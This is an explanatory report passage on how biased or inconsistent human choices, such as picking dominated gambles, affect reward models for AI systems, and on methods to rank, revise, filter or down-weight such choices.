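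The researchers then put the two conflicting answers on one screen and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. Students who thought the answers should match could change either one, change both, or keep both after all. For choices that formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, students could rank the options or decline to.

The researchers mixed in similar screens about choices that were already consistent, to measure how readily people change an answer just because someone asks. Among the 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later, students revised their choices in 46.0% of the inconsistent cases and 1.9% of the consistent ones. From the first choices to the end of the second session, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible, and cycles from 38.1% to 5.3%.

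One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Some students chose differently depending on whether the screen showed, in grey, outcomes that were once possible but no longer were. Benjamin and colleagues connect this to regret, which people may still care about after reflection.

Dominance was not among the principles they tested, but the procedure suits it well. A rater who chose G− in combined form and G+ in split form could see both answers together and settle on one. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues' toggling exercise had only a modest effect on later choices, perhaps because people had to apply what they learned to a new question. Here, raters would correct their original answer with both forms in view. The main drawback is the time it takes, which was about an hour per session for the students, so a developer would probably use the procedure on a sample of raters instead of on every comparison.

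### Whether clearer questions manufacture agreement

One objection to these methods is that they produce the answers the developer's model expects. If raters learn to calculate partial return and choose by it, a model that assumes partial return will fit their choices, but the fit then provides little evidence of what they want.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their values, not the values themselves. They could check this because they had taught participants the game's true scoring. In most conditions, the adjusted choices produced reward functions that led to better play. But when participants had learned to calculate partial return, their choices fitted that rule much better and the learned reward led to worse play. The researchers attribute this to a technical weakness in learning from partial return. Either way, raters can conform more closely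 to the model while the learned reward gets worse, and a developer who doesn't know the true reward would not notice.

Benjamin and colleagues have a stronger defence, since their students could reject a principle and in one case persistently did. Reconsideration also did not systematically change how risk-averse the students were, as it might have if the researchers had been pushing them towards particular investments. But the comparison with consistent choices is less decisive than it looks, because students who chose inconsistently saw screens stating that they had chosen one way in one question and the other way in another, which may have suggested that something needed fixing.

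The objection also depends on there being a neutral question to return to. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly a form of survey research, in which developers select the raters and tell them in advance how to interpret good behaviour. They find that current practice falls short of survey standards, including the standard that questions measure what they are supposed to. By that reasoning, keeping the combined form is also a design decision, and it leads most people to choose G−.

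Listing matching branches or stating the minimum prize is easier to defend than teaching raters a formula, because it gives them facts about the options and leaves them to decide how much those facts matter. Developers can check for unwanted influence by also trying each new display on pairs in which neither option dominates. If a display reduces dominated choices but doesn't change choices on these other pairs, it has probably helped raters understand the options without changing their tastes.

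The split form does not fully pass this test, because it also reversed the usual choices in Birnbaum, Johnson and Longbottom's version of the Allais paradox. A developer could use it only for pairs with a dominated option, but raters would then see a different format whenever one option was plainly worse, and might learn to recognise it. Using the split form for every pair avoids that problem, but it also changes choices that were never wrong. If the developer records the display and wording with each label, they can at least fit the reward model to each version separately and see which results depend on the format.

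## Deciding whether a violation is a mistake

A developer who fits a separate reward model to each display gets two models that rank G+ and G− in opposite orders. To choose between them, the developer needs a reason to think that one set of choices better reflects what raters want. Behavioural welfare economists face the same problem when they evaluate policies for people whose choices depend on how the options are described. They have a rule for ranking options when choices conflict, and several ways to identify choices that shouldn't count.

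### Ranking options when choices conflict

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel set out the rule in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They describe each choice by the set of options available and the frame, meaning any feature of the situation that can affect the choice but that a planner would ignore when judging which option is better. Examples are the order of the options, the default, and whether a gamble appears in combined or split form. The rule is:

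x ranks above y if the person never chooses y, under any admissible frame, when x is also available.

This gives the same ranking as ordinary economics when choices are consistent, and leaves the options unranked when choices conflict. It also never produces a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. Someone offered all three would have to choose one, but that ranking would mean they never choose an option when the one above it is available.

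The word "admissible" matters most. Before applying the rule, the analyst decides which choices may count as evidence of welfare, a set that economists call the welfare-relevant domain. Take a rater who chooses G− in combined form and G+ in split form:

| Displays admitted as evidence | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Both | None |
| Split form only | G+ above G− |
| Combined form only | G− above G+ |

Excluding choices from the evidence can add rankings but never remove them. An analyst who excludes enough choices can get a complete ranking, so the reason for an exclusion has to be independent of the ranking it produces. For example, excluding choices made in the combined form because it makes people choose the wrong gamble would be circular without separate grounds for calling that gamble wrong.

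Standard reward modeling skips this step, using every choice and resolving conflicts by majority. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the developer would conclude from the same choices that they do not yet support recommending either gamble over the other.

The word "never" makes the rule strict. Someone who prefers G+ but slips 14% of the time, the rate Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues estimated, has a 78% chance of choosing G− at least once in ten attempts, which would leave the pair unranked. The developer therefore has to separate slips from settled choices before applying the rule, for example by repeating questions. The rule also applies to one person at a time, but most experiments show each person only one display.

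### Improvable choices

*When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) defines the choices that an analyst should exclude. A choice is "improvable" if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and a perfect ability to optimise would have chosen differently. The paper uses this term instead of "mistake" because a quick, rough decision can be a sensible use of effort and still be improvable. Choosing G− costs 40 cents on average, so a rater may be right not to spend a minute checking. But a planner who decides for many people at once can check once for all of them, and so can an AI system that makes the same recommendation to thousands of users.

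Formally, the best choice solves

maximise u(F(· | x, I)) over all x in X

where X is the set of options, F gives the probabilities of the consequences of option x given the information I, and u says how much the person values that distribution of consequences. Three things can go wrong. The person may misunderstand the options or their consequences, which Bernheim and colleagues call characterisation failure. They may understand everything and still fail to pick the best option, which is optimisation failure. Or they may pursue the wrong aims, which is judgment failure.

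The researchers doubt that anyone can prove a judgment failure. Suppose someone claims that people who drink a lot of sugary drinks give too little weight to their health. The evidence might be that drinkers don't think about health when they choose, or underestimate the risks. Either would show characterisation failure, meaning that they missed or misunderstood a consequence. If a person knows all the consequences and still wants the drink, no further fact can show that they are wrong. The same would be true of a rater who saw that G+ offers at least as good a chance of every amount and still wanted G−.

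The combined and split forms of each gamble describe the same probabilities of the same prizes, so F is identical and u must give both forms the same value. By the definition, a person who chooses G− in one form and G+ in the other has therefore made an improvable choice at least once, unless they are indifferent between the two gambles. If they care only about the money and prefer more of it, the improvable choice is G−.

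### Asking people which rules they want to follow

That conclusion assumes that raters want to respect dominance. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. They first showed participants six rules of rational choice, using coloured circles to stand for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves, and the decision could determine their payment. The researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as a reversed dominance rule that picks the dominated lottery, to check that participants weren't simply agreeing with whatever they saw.

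Participants endorsed the standard rules about 85% of the time and the opposite rules about 10% of the time. Dominance was the most popular rule, with 90% endorsing it and 9% endorsing its opposite.

Next, participants chose between lotteries that earlier experimenters had used to produce violations. Endorsing a rule did not help people follow it. Of those who endorsed dominance, 85% violated it at least once in four questions. The researchers then showed each participant the rule next to the choices that broke it and explained which choices would have followed the rule. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

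| Rule endorsed | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left both as they were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Opposite of dominance | 16 | 44% | 19% | 38% |

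(Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that a person who picks an option from three should also pick it when one of the others is removed.)

Nielsen and Rehbeck treat a violation as a mistake if the person corrects the choice, and they conclude that many violations are mistakes because people corrected 47% of them overall. Dominance fits this conclusion poorly, because people corrected fewer than a third of their dominance violations even though it was the rule they most wanted to follow.

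Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time. They reasoned that some people will change their choices to fit any rule on the screen, so corrections must be more common for the standard rule than for its opposite to show that people saw their choices as mistakes. They also accounted for each participant contributing several observations. The difference was statistically reliable for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but not for the other four rules. They found no evidence that people saw their dominance violations as mistakes.

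This falls short of showing that people did not see the violations as mistakes. The comparison for dominance uses only 16 violations of the opposite rule, made by at most ten people, so it could have detected only a very large difference. Bayle and colleagues suspect that dominance is too complex for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out.

A new online experiment with 451 people tested the independence of irrelevant alternatives. People corrected 21% of violations of the rule and 7% of violations of its opposite, which supports the original finding for this rule. But 51% of participants endorsed the opposite rule, compared with 12% in the original laboratory experiment. A developer who asks online raters to endorse abstract principles should expect many of them to endorse nonsensical ones, and should include a few such principles to measure how often this happens.

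### A reason to choose the dominated lottery

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that the original experiment made the rules look too good. Next to their absurd opposites the rules seemed obviously right, and nothing in the display suggested why a person might want to break them. One such reason is regret. In this example from their experiment, a single draw determines what both lotteries pay:

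| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| L2 pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Adding up the chances shows that L1 dominates L2. Both have a 20% chance of paying €30, but L1 has a 62% chance of paying at least €9, compared with 58% for L2. On average, L1 pays 36 cents more.

However, someone who chooses L1 has a 20% chance of getting nothing and learning that L2 would have paid €30. The worst that can happen with L2 is to get €9 and miss €30, a shortfall of €21. Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, allows large shortfalls to hurt more than in proportion to their size. In a simple version, Q(d) is how strongly a person feels about being d euros better or worse off than with the other lottery. L2 is then the better choice if

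0.18 · Q(9) − 0.20 · Q(21) − 0.42 · Q(9) + 0.20 · Q(30) > 0

which simplifies to Q(30) − Q(21) > 1.2 · Q(9). If feelings are exactly proportional to money, the left side is 9 and the right side 10.8, so the person should choose L1. But only a slight departure from proportionality is needed. With Q(d) = d^1.1, the left side is 13.7 and the right side 13.5, and L2 is better.

Herweg and colleagues report that 42% of 90 people chose L2 when Loomes, Chris Starmer and Sugden tested a version with smaller prizes in 1992. Some of them may have failed to add up the columns. But a person who wants to avoid the regret has a reason to choose L2 even if they read everything correctly. If the description of each outcome includes how the person will feel about it, getting nothing while L2 pays €30 is worse than getting nothing while L2 pays €9, and L1 no longer dominates.

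This defence doesn't extend to choosing G−. When the tickets line up as in the split form, G+ pays at least as much on every ticket, so choosing it never leads to regret. If each gamble has its own separate draw, choosing G+ still carries less expected regret. A person choosing between two separate draws of G− would expect equal regret either way, and replacing one of them with the better gamble G+ lowers the expected regret of choosing that one and raises the expected regret of choosing the other.

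### How many violations are intentional

In their own experiment, Herweg and colleagues asked 237 participants in Bonn to consider four rules, without the absurd opposites, and to make 20 choices between lotteries. Everyone then reviewed all their choices, even those that broke no rule. The researchers called a violation a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the rule, and intentional if the person kept violating the rule and ended up not endorsing it. About 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional.

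Dominance was the exception. Across two questions, 124 people chose a dominated lottery at least once. Of these, 41 made a mistake by the researchers' definition and 34 violated dominance intentionally, so 45% of the 75 clear cases were intentional. The other 49 fitted neither description, for example because they endorsed dominance but kept violating it.

The share of violations that count as intentional depends heavily on whether researchers include people who did not endorse dominance at the beginning. Nielsen and Rehbeck left them out, and only 13% of the clear violations were then intentional, but this removes the participants most likely to reject the rule. Including them can count mistakes as intentional because, as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to let it choose for them. Some of the 34 may have believed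 in dominance, wanted to choose for themselves, and never noticed that L2 was dominated.

Another 112 people saw the lotteries with the prizes listed from lowest to highest and no indication of which prizes went together. In this display, L1 offers a 38% chance of €0, a 42% chance of €9 and a 20% chance of €30, and L2 offers 42%, 38% and 20% chances of the same prizes. Nobody chose a dominated lottery. The new display made the dominance easy to see, but it also removed the information a person would need to anticipate regret, so the result doesn't establish whether the earlier violations were mistakes.

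There is one hint that regret was not the main cause. The researchers presented the original lotteries in two ways, as a table like the one above and as a written list of the winning numbers for each prize. Earlier experimenters had found that regret affects choices much less when lotteries are listed, because people are less likely to compare what the two would pay on the same draw. But Herweg and colleagues found no systematic difference in behaviour between the two displays.

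### Testing for misunderstanding and low confidence

Asking people to revise their choices is slow, and the answers are hard to interpret. Bernheim and colleagues evaluated three other ways to detect improvable choices, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They examined two common patterns that might be either preferences or errors, but did not study dominance violations.

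One pattern is caution about small amounts. People chose between a sure payment and a chance of $30, with the sure payment set $1 above or below the gamble's average payout. Someone who cared only about the average would take the sure payment half the time, but people took it about three-quarters of the time. The other pattern is the common ratio effect, which is related to the Allais paradox. Many people prefer $23 for certain to an 80% chance of $30, but become more willing to take the riskier option when both chances are divided by five, giving a 20% chance of $23 or a 16% chance of $30. This change violates expected utility theory.

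The most direct test is to ask people what they think the options are. Participants filled in a table giving the chance and the payment for each colour of ticket, and made mistakes in 11% of the tables for lotteries. Those who filled in the tables correctly chose the sure payment more often (75% of the time, against 67% for the rest) and showed a larger common ratio effect. These results give no reason to think that misunderstanding causes either the caution or the common ratio effect.

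The test can miss errors, though. Participants also made choices with no risk, in which every ticket in an option paid the same amount and they only had to work out which amount was larger. They chose the larger amount 97% of the time when they had filled in the table correctly and 65% of the time when they had not. Even so, a quarter of the wrong choices came from people with correct tables. The test probably misses more errors with lotteries, which are harder.

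Another test is to ask people how confident they are, on the assumption that low confidence suggests a poor decision. Surprisingly, when confidence was below 50 out of 100, people took the sure payment only 43% of the time, compared with 78% otherwise, and the common ratio effect reversed. Taken at face value, this would mean that people err by taking too much risk.

In a follow-up with 600 people, Bernheim and colleagues asked participants why they were less than fully confident, and the answers suggested a simpler explanation. For half of the choices between lotteries, the top-rated reason was that the chosen option was risky. People who take a gamble know they may lose, and they report this as low confidence even if they think the gamble was the right choice. Reasons that suggest a poor decision, such as not understanding the options or relying on a doubtful shortcut, were rated highest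 for only 22% of choices, though the figure was 38% with a more precise question.

### Removing the risk

The remaining test, pattern matching, is to look for the same behaviour in a task where it can only be an error. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, gives the best-known example. His participants valued sets of 100 boxes containing money. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty. In the lottery, the payment was the content of one box drawn at random. In what he calls the lottery's mirror, the payment was the average of all the boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. Tastes about risk cannot affect the value of a mirror, so any valuation other than $22.50 is a mistake.

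People made the same errors with mirrors as with lotteries. They overvalued lotteries with a small chance of a prize and undervalued those with a large chance, and did the opposite when the boxes contained losses. This pattern was about 97% as strong for mirrors, and loss aversion (giving losses more weight than gains) was about 80% as strong. People who deviated most from the average payout with lotteries also tended to do so with mirrors (correlation 0.68). Oprea concludes that much of what economists call risk preference is a response to complexity and should carry little weight in judgments about welfare. Simpler arithmetic made little difference. With students and payments five times as large, the first pattern was 82% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

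Bernheim and colleagues offer a different explanation, that many participants did not realise the riskless tasks were riskless. If people mistake a riskless task for a lottery, they will apply their ordinary caution to it, so we can't tell from the resemblance whether that caution is an error. They tested this by adding a prominent reminder that the task involved no risk, and by running a version with Oprea's kind of display on 1,200 new people. The table shows how often people chose the sure payment, or its equivalent in the riskless task. Someone who always chose the higher average payout would choose it 50% of the time.

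| Version | Lotteries | Riskless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original display | 76% | 64% |
| Original display with reminder | 77% | 56% |
| Oprea's kind of display | 78% | 60% |
| Oprea's kind of display with reminder | 76% | 53% |
| Oprea's kind of display, people who made no errors in a comprehension quiz | 81% | 49% |

Caution nearly disappeared from the riskless tasks once people understood them, but remained just as strong for lotteries.

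Oprea had replied to a similar criticism by arguing that quiz errors identify inattentive people, who take shortcuts in every task. Bernheim and colleagues found that people without quiz errors were slightly more cautious with lotteries rather than less, although Oprea's own data tend in the opposite direction. Oprea also argued that feedback during the quiz corrects misunderstandings, but people who made quiz errors were more likely to misunderstand the tasks later, despite the feedback.

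The reply is convincing for small-stakes caution and the common ratio effect, but less so for Oprea's original results, which concerned other patterns and used valuations instead of single choices. In any case, the dispute is about choices with no objectively correct answer. Dominance already establishes that G+ is better than G−, so a developer doesn't need riskless copies of them to show it.

The other two tests would probably miss the problem with G−. A rater could copy every prize and probability into a table correctly and still choose G−, since most people chose it even when the probabilities were displayed more clearly. Raters would probably not report low confidence either, given how much Birnbaum and Navarrete's students offered to pay to keep the dominated gamble. The understanding test works better for the uncertainty effect, where a developer can ask raters to name the lowest prize.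 Correct answers would rule out misreading, but not the influence of a word like "lottery".

### Preference or failure to understand

When a person sees a rule they endorsed next to a choice that breaks it and changes neither, they may be standing by their preference, or they may not see the conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck say their data cannot separate these explanations. They also suggest fatigue as a possible reason, since people left 31% of violations unchanged the first time they reviewed a rule and 40% the last time, although this difference could be due to chance.

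Several results suggest a failure to understand. When people reviewed their choices, they were least likely to act on the three rules that involve mixing lotteries, including dominance. Mixing makes these rules the hardest to apply. In an online experiment on the independence axiom, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people who scored higher on questions about the instructions were less likely to leave a conflict unresolved. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found that few people who preferred G− seemed to know that it was worse.

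Correcting a choice is also imperfect evidence of understanding. In the same online experiment, people with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit the rule about twice as often as they dropped the rule (36% against 17%). People with above-average scores did both about equally often. Some corrections may therefore come from people who trust the rule more than their own judgment, without working out why their choice broke it.

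A better way to separate the explanations is to make the dominance easier to see without removing any possible reason for the choice. The split form does this for G+ and G−. The prizes, the probabilities and any dislike of gambling are the same in both displays, so a real preference for G− should persist in the split form, but for most people it doesn't. This is an independent reason to exclude choices made in the combined form. Bernheim and Rangel's rule then ranks G+ above G− for a rater who consistently chooses G+ in the split form.

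Nobody has run the equivalent test for L1 and L2. The display that eliminated the violations also hid the information about regret, so it changed both raters' reasons for choosing and the difficulty of the choice. Bernheim and colleagues argue that wrongly excluding a valid choice is worse than missing an improvable one, partly because another test may still catch the improvable choice. By that standard, a developer should not exclude a choice of L2 on the evidence so far. A fairer test would keep the table and add a line stating that L1 has a 62% chance of paying at least €9, L2 has a 58% chance, and their chances of paying €30 are equal. The developer could also give each lottery its own draw, so that regret could not explain any remaining choices of L2.

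## Removing or down-weighting suspect choices

When a developer has reason to distrust some choices, the simplest response is to leave them out of the training data or give them less weight. Health economists have long done this with the choices of people who fail dominance tests, and have argued for at least twenty years about whether they should.

### Dropping a choice, a question or a rater

Suppose 100 raters see G+ and G− in combined form, another 100 see the split form, and they violate dominance at the rates Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found. G− then gets 68 choices in combined form and 18 in split form. A developer could filter these data in several ways:

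| What the developer removes | Choices of G+ left | Choices of G− left | Fitted reward gap in favour of G+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 114 | 86 | 0.28 |
| Every choice of G− | 114 | 0 | No finite value |
| Every choice made in combined form | 82 | 18 | 1.52 |
| Every rater who chose G− | 114 | 0 | No finite value |

Removing only the dominated choices leaves data that unanimously favour G+, however many raters chose G−, so the developer's rule replaces the raters' judgment. The rule ranks this pair correctly, but the reward model learns that G+ is vastly better even though the gambles differ by only 40p on average, because the fit keeps improving as the gap between their learned rewards grows.

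Removing a type of question avoids this problem because the filter ignores the answers. The remaining choices can still disagree with the developer, and 18 of them do. The welfare argument for excluding combined-form choices also supports this filter. But the filter works only if raters have also answered a clearer version of the question.

Removing raters has the same effect on this pair as removing their choices, but it also discards every other answer that 86 people gave. It makes sense only if a bad answer to one question is evidence about a person's other answers.

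Instead of removing suspect choices, a developer can multiply their loss by a weight w between 0 and 1. If the developer has only the combined form and applies the weight to choices of G−, the fitted gap is log(32 / (68w)), so G+ scores higher than G− if w is below 0.47. The gap is 0.16 at w = 0.4 and 1.55 at w = 0.1, so the size of G+'s advantage depends mainly on the w the developer picks.

### Deleting respondents in health economics

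In a discrete choice experiment, patients choose between treatments that differ in benefits, risks and cost, and analysts fit essentially the same model of choice that developers use for reward models. *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* (Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 112 such experiments published in 2015. Researchers used dominance tests in 28 of them, and in 46% of those 28 they excluded participants because of the results. In ten studies, researchers checked whether exclusion changed their findings, and it never did.

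That is only weakly reassuring, because there were few people to exclude. In the studies for which Tervonen and colleagues obtained figures, between 0% and 21% of people chose the dominated option, and the share exceeded 10% in only one study. These tests resemble the obvious pairs in Birnbaum's experiments. Removing a few per cent of respondents can't change much, but a filter based on G+ and G− would remove most respondents.

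Random error also explains many of the failures. If one option's reward is higher by 2, the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 predicts that 12% of people will pick the other one. Tervonen and colleagues made the equivalent calculation for 14 tests. The failure rate was below the prediction in seven, about equal to it in five and above it in two. Someone who fails such a test may have made one mistake and answered everything else soundly. But random error can't explain why most people choose the worse option with G−, because the model never predicts that a majority will do so.

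Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, argue that deletion can remove valid preferences, make the sample unrepresentative and reduce statistical power. They argue that analysts may mislabel some choices as irrational, not that every choice is rational.

Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009), in *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, asked people to think aloud while they chose. Some people whom the usual tests classified as irrational gave explanations that made sense. Many who seemed to want less of a good thing had inferred something that the question didn't mention. For instance, some assumed that a more expensive medical test would be a better one. Someone who reasons this way may pick the more expensive of two tests that otherwise look identical, and so fail a dominance check for a good reason.

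Thinking aloud can also reveal answers that should get less weight. Healthcare Economist's *Think aloud a tool for experimental economists* (2009) quotes an unemployed participant in the same research who first ruled out a £48 option as unaffordable, but found that after more questions "the cost was coming out of the equation". The participant still couldn't afford £48, so their later answers are probably a weaker guide to what they would want in real life.

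A recent experiment shows how much data a dominance filter can discard. Genie, Reed and Ozdemir (2026), in *Guidance or Misdirection*, studied 626 patients with heart failure. One question offered patients no device or either of two implantable devices that carried risks and no benefits, and 54% chose a device. The researchers then told a random half of this group that the device would not improve their daily activities and could kill them or cause complications. Of these 170 patients, 71% still chose a device.

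Yet the patients who failed the test made sensible trade-offs in the rest of the survey. They favoured devices that improved their physical functioning and avoided those with higher risks of death or complications. Excluding them would have discarded over half the sample, along with much information about how patients weigh benefits against risks, and would probably have made patients look less keen on devices than they are.

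Why they chose a useless device is less clear. In interviews before the survey, three of six patients made the same choice, and all three called it a mistake when asked about it. But most patients who were warned in the main survey did not change their answer, and some may have felt that any treatment was better than none. The warning also made patients more likely to refuse a device in later questions, even when the devices offered real benefits, and made their choices about 25% less consistent.

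### Tests that look for careless raters

If a single dominance test is a poor guide to a person's other answers, a developer could judge raters by all of their choices together. Jonker, Roudijk and Maas compared the two approaches in four new surveys in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*. In all but one scenario, dominance tests and repeated questions were considerably worse at identifying bad respondents than a statistic called root likelihood. Root likelihood is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the fitted model assigns to a person's choices, so it needs no extra questions. A low value means the model predicts the person's choices poorly, perhaps because they were guessing.

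Filtering by root likelihood is useful against careless raters, but it can remove the wrong raters when most of them share a bias. Suppose raters see many pairs like G+ and G−, 68% choose the dominated gamble each time, and the reward model is flexible enough to fit that rate. A rater who always chooses the dominated gamble then scores 0.68, one who flips a coin scores about 0.47, and one who always chooses correctly scores 0.32. The filter would therefore remove the correct raters before the random ones.

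Methods that rely on agreement between raters have a similar weakness. Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object that standard training treats pairs on which raters disagree just like unanimous ones, which forces models to fit inconsistent labels. Agreement is a reasonable sign of reliability when errors are random, but not when nearly everyone makes the same error.

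### Who is left after filtering

Filtering raters changes whose preferences the reward model learns. As noted earlier, violation rates for hidden pairs fall with education, from about 70% for school leavers to 60% for people with bachelor's degrees and 50% for those with PhDs. If a pool has 100 people from each group and the filter removes everyone who chooses the dominated gamble, 30 school leavers, 40 people with bachelor's degrees and 50 with PhDs remain. The share with PhDs rises from 33% to 42%, and the share of school leavers falls from 33% to 25%.

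Requiring raters to pass two hidden pairs would shift the balance further. If their answers to the two pairs were independent, PhDs would make up half of those who remained. In practice people's answers are correlated, so the shift would be smaller. Developers have no rule for how strict to make the filter. According to *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics*, health researchers also have no standard for how many failed tests make a respondent's data unacceptable.

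The effect also varies between samples. Birnbaum's *Decision Making in the Lab and on the Web* (2000) gives violation rates by education and gender for two groups of internet volunteers. If a sample had equal numbers of people without degrees, with bachelor's degrees and with doctorates, removing violations at the first group's rates would raise the share of doctorates from a third to 40%. The second group's rates would raise it only to 35%, mainly because education made almost no difference among the men in that group.

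In the first group, women were also more likely than men to choose the dominated gamble on one hidden pair (55% versus 35%). Removing everyone who chose it would reduce the share of women from 57% to 47%.

This matters if the people removed want different things from an AI system than those who remain. Suppose 70% of school leavers, 50% of graduates and 30% of PhDs prefer a plainly worded answer to a technical one. With equal numbers in each group, raters are evenly split. After the filter, 47% of the remaining raters prefer the plain answer, so the reward model favours the technical one. Choosing G− is not evidence that a person is wrong about which explanation is easier to follow.

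The developer can partly correct for this by giving the remaining school leavers a weight of 1.5, which restores their original share of one third. But this works only for characteristics the developer has recorded. It also assumes that the school leavers who passed the test have the same tastes as those who failed.

### Filtering by consistency

A filter can change the reward model's results even when it doesn't change the raters' mix of education and gender. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They measured each rater's inconsistency on each theme, such as a particular kind of danger, by dividing the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across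 all themes.

Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in how inconsistent raters were. But more inconsistent raters tended to give lower harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so keeping only consistent raters produces a stricter set of labels.

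To see how often filtering out inconsistent raters would change a decision, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five raters and labelled a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that filtering flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts, but this figure appears to be the sum of two counts in their appendix. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of only consistent raters changed the label for 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, and panels of only inconsistent raters changed it for 11. A developer would keep only the consistent raters, which changed about 11% of labels. That is still a lot for a step that many would treat as routine cleaning.

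Whether the new labels are better is a separate question. Some of the ratings are hard to defend and probably don't reflect any settled view. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. In PRISM, the dataset that includes the question about South Africa's president, one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

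However, the ratio used for the filter measures how much a person's scores vary within a theme, not this kind of contradiction, and prompts within a theme can differ in how harmful they are. A rater who gives 10 to a question about the history of gun laws and 95 to a request for bomb-making instructions looks less consistent than one who gives 90 to every question about weapons, even though the first rater is drawing the distinction a developer needs. Some of the added strictness may therefore come from favouring people who condemn whole subjects. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether filtering or weighting by their measures improves the resulting reward model.

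A more direct test would be to have each rater score some items twice and compare the scores. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project, and they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. Repeated items would catch the person who scored the same greeting 10 and 100, but not someone who chooses G− every time.

### The same bias in the remaining pairs

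Deleting dominated choices leaves other choices with the same cause in the data. If the top prize of G− is raised from $96 to $96.10, G+ no longer dominates it, because only the altered gamble can pay more than $96. But the altered gamble still pays 32 cents less than G+ on average, and it still lists two large prizes and one small one. Most people would presumably still choose it for the same reason as before, and a dominance filter would keep all of those choices.

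A reward model trained on such pairs can learn that listing a good prize twice makes a gamble better. It can then apply this bias to G+ and G−, even though the developer removed the clearest evidence of it by deleting every choice of G− from the data.

The filter would also remove very little from ordinary data, because pairs like G+ and G− rarely arise by chance. The way the branches are listed could still affect choices in many other pairs.

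Written answers have the same problem. A rater who picks a long incorrect solution over a short correct one, because length looks like effort, will probably also favour length when both solutions are correct. A check against the known answer can flag only the choice of the incorrect solution.

Most raters have this bias, so removing raters instead of choices would not solve the problem. Few raters would pass several hidden pairs in a row, and those removed would include many who respect dominance whenever they can see it. In the second group of internet volunteers in *Decision Making in the Lab and on the Web*, 54% chose the worse gamble, G−, in combined form but the better gamble in split form.

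### Lowering β for choices that look biased

Horter and colleagues propose a way to keep all the data while relying less on suspect choices. For each comparison, a language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The rationality parameter for that comparison is then

β = σ(k · (θ − D))

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the larger of their two experiments, θ was 0.40 and k was 30. A choice with D = 0.3 then gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05.

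The judge scores the answer that the rater chose, so two people who answer the same question differently get different values of β. In the Linda problem, a rater who commits the conjunction fallacy gets a low β, while one who avoids it keeps a high β. In a smaller experiment with 21 test questions, the trained model answered correctly 54.6% of the time when β depended on the chosen answer. When β depended only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias, accuracy was 9.4%, no better than with a fixed β. Lowering β for everyone who answers a question doesn't change which answer has the most support, so the model still learns the majority's answer.

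The larger experiment, described earlier, used simulated raters and covered 29 biases in about 29,000 test cases. Each case usually had three labels for the biased answer and one for the correct answer. The trained models then answered new questions.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Accuracy with β fixed at 1 | Accuracy with variable β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
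| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The language model scored 42.4% before this training, so training with a variable β improved it even when the data mostly favoured the wrong answer. Setting β to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 for every comparison, or choosing it at random, did not help. The method also worked with a second language model, though less well, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 60.0%. Performance on a separate test of truthfulness hardly changed.

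The gains depended on how accurately the judge identified the biased answer, which it did in 82.2% of validation pairs overall. For the 21 biases where it was right more than 85% of the time, using the variable β instead of the fixed one raised the trained model's accuracy by over 80 percentage points. For the four biases where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point.

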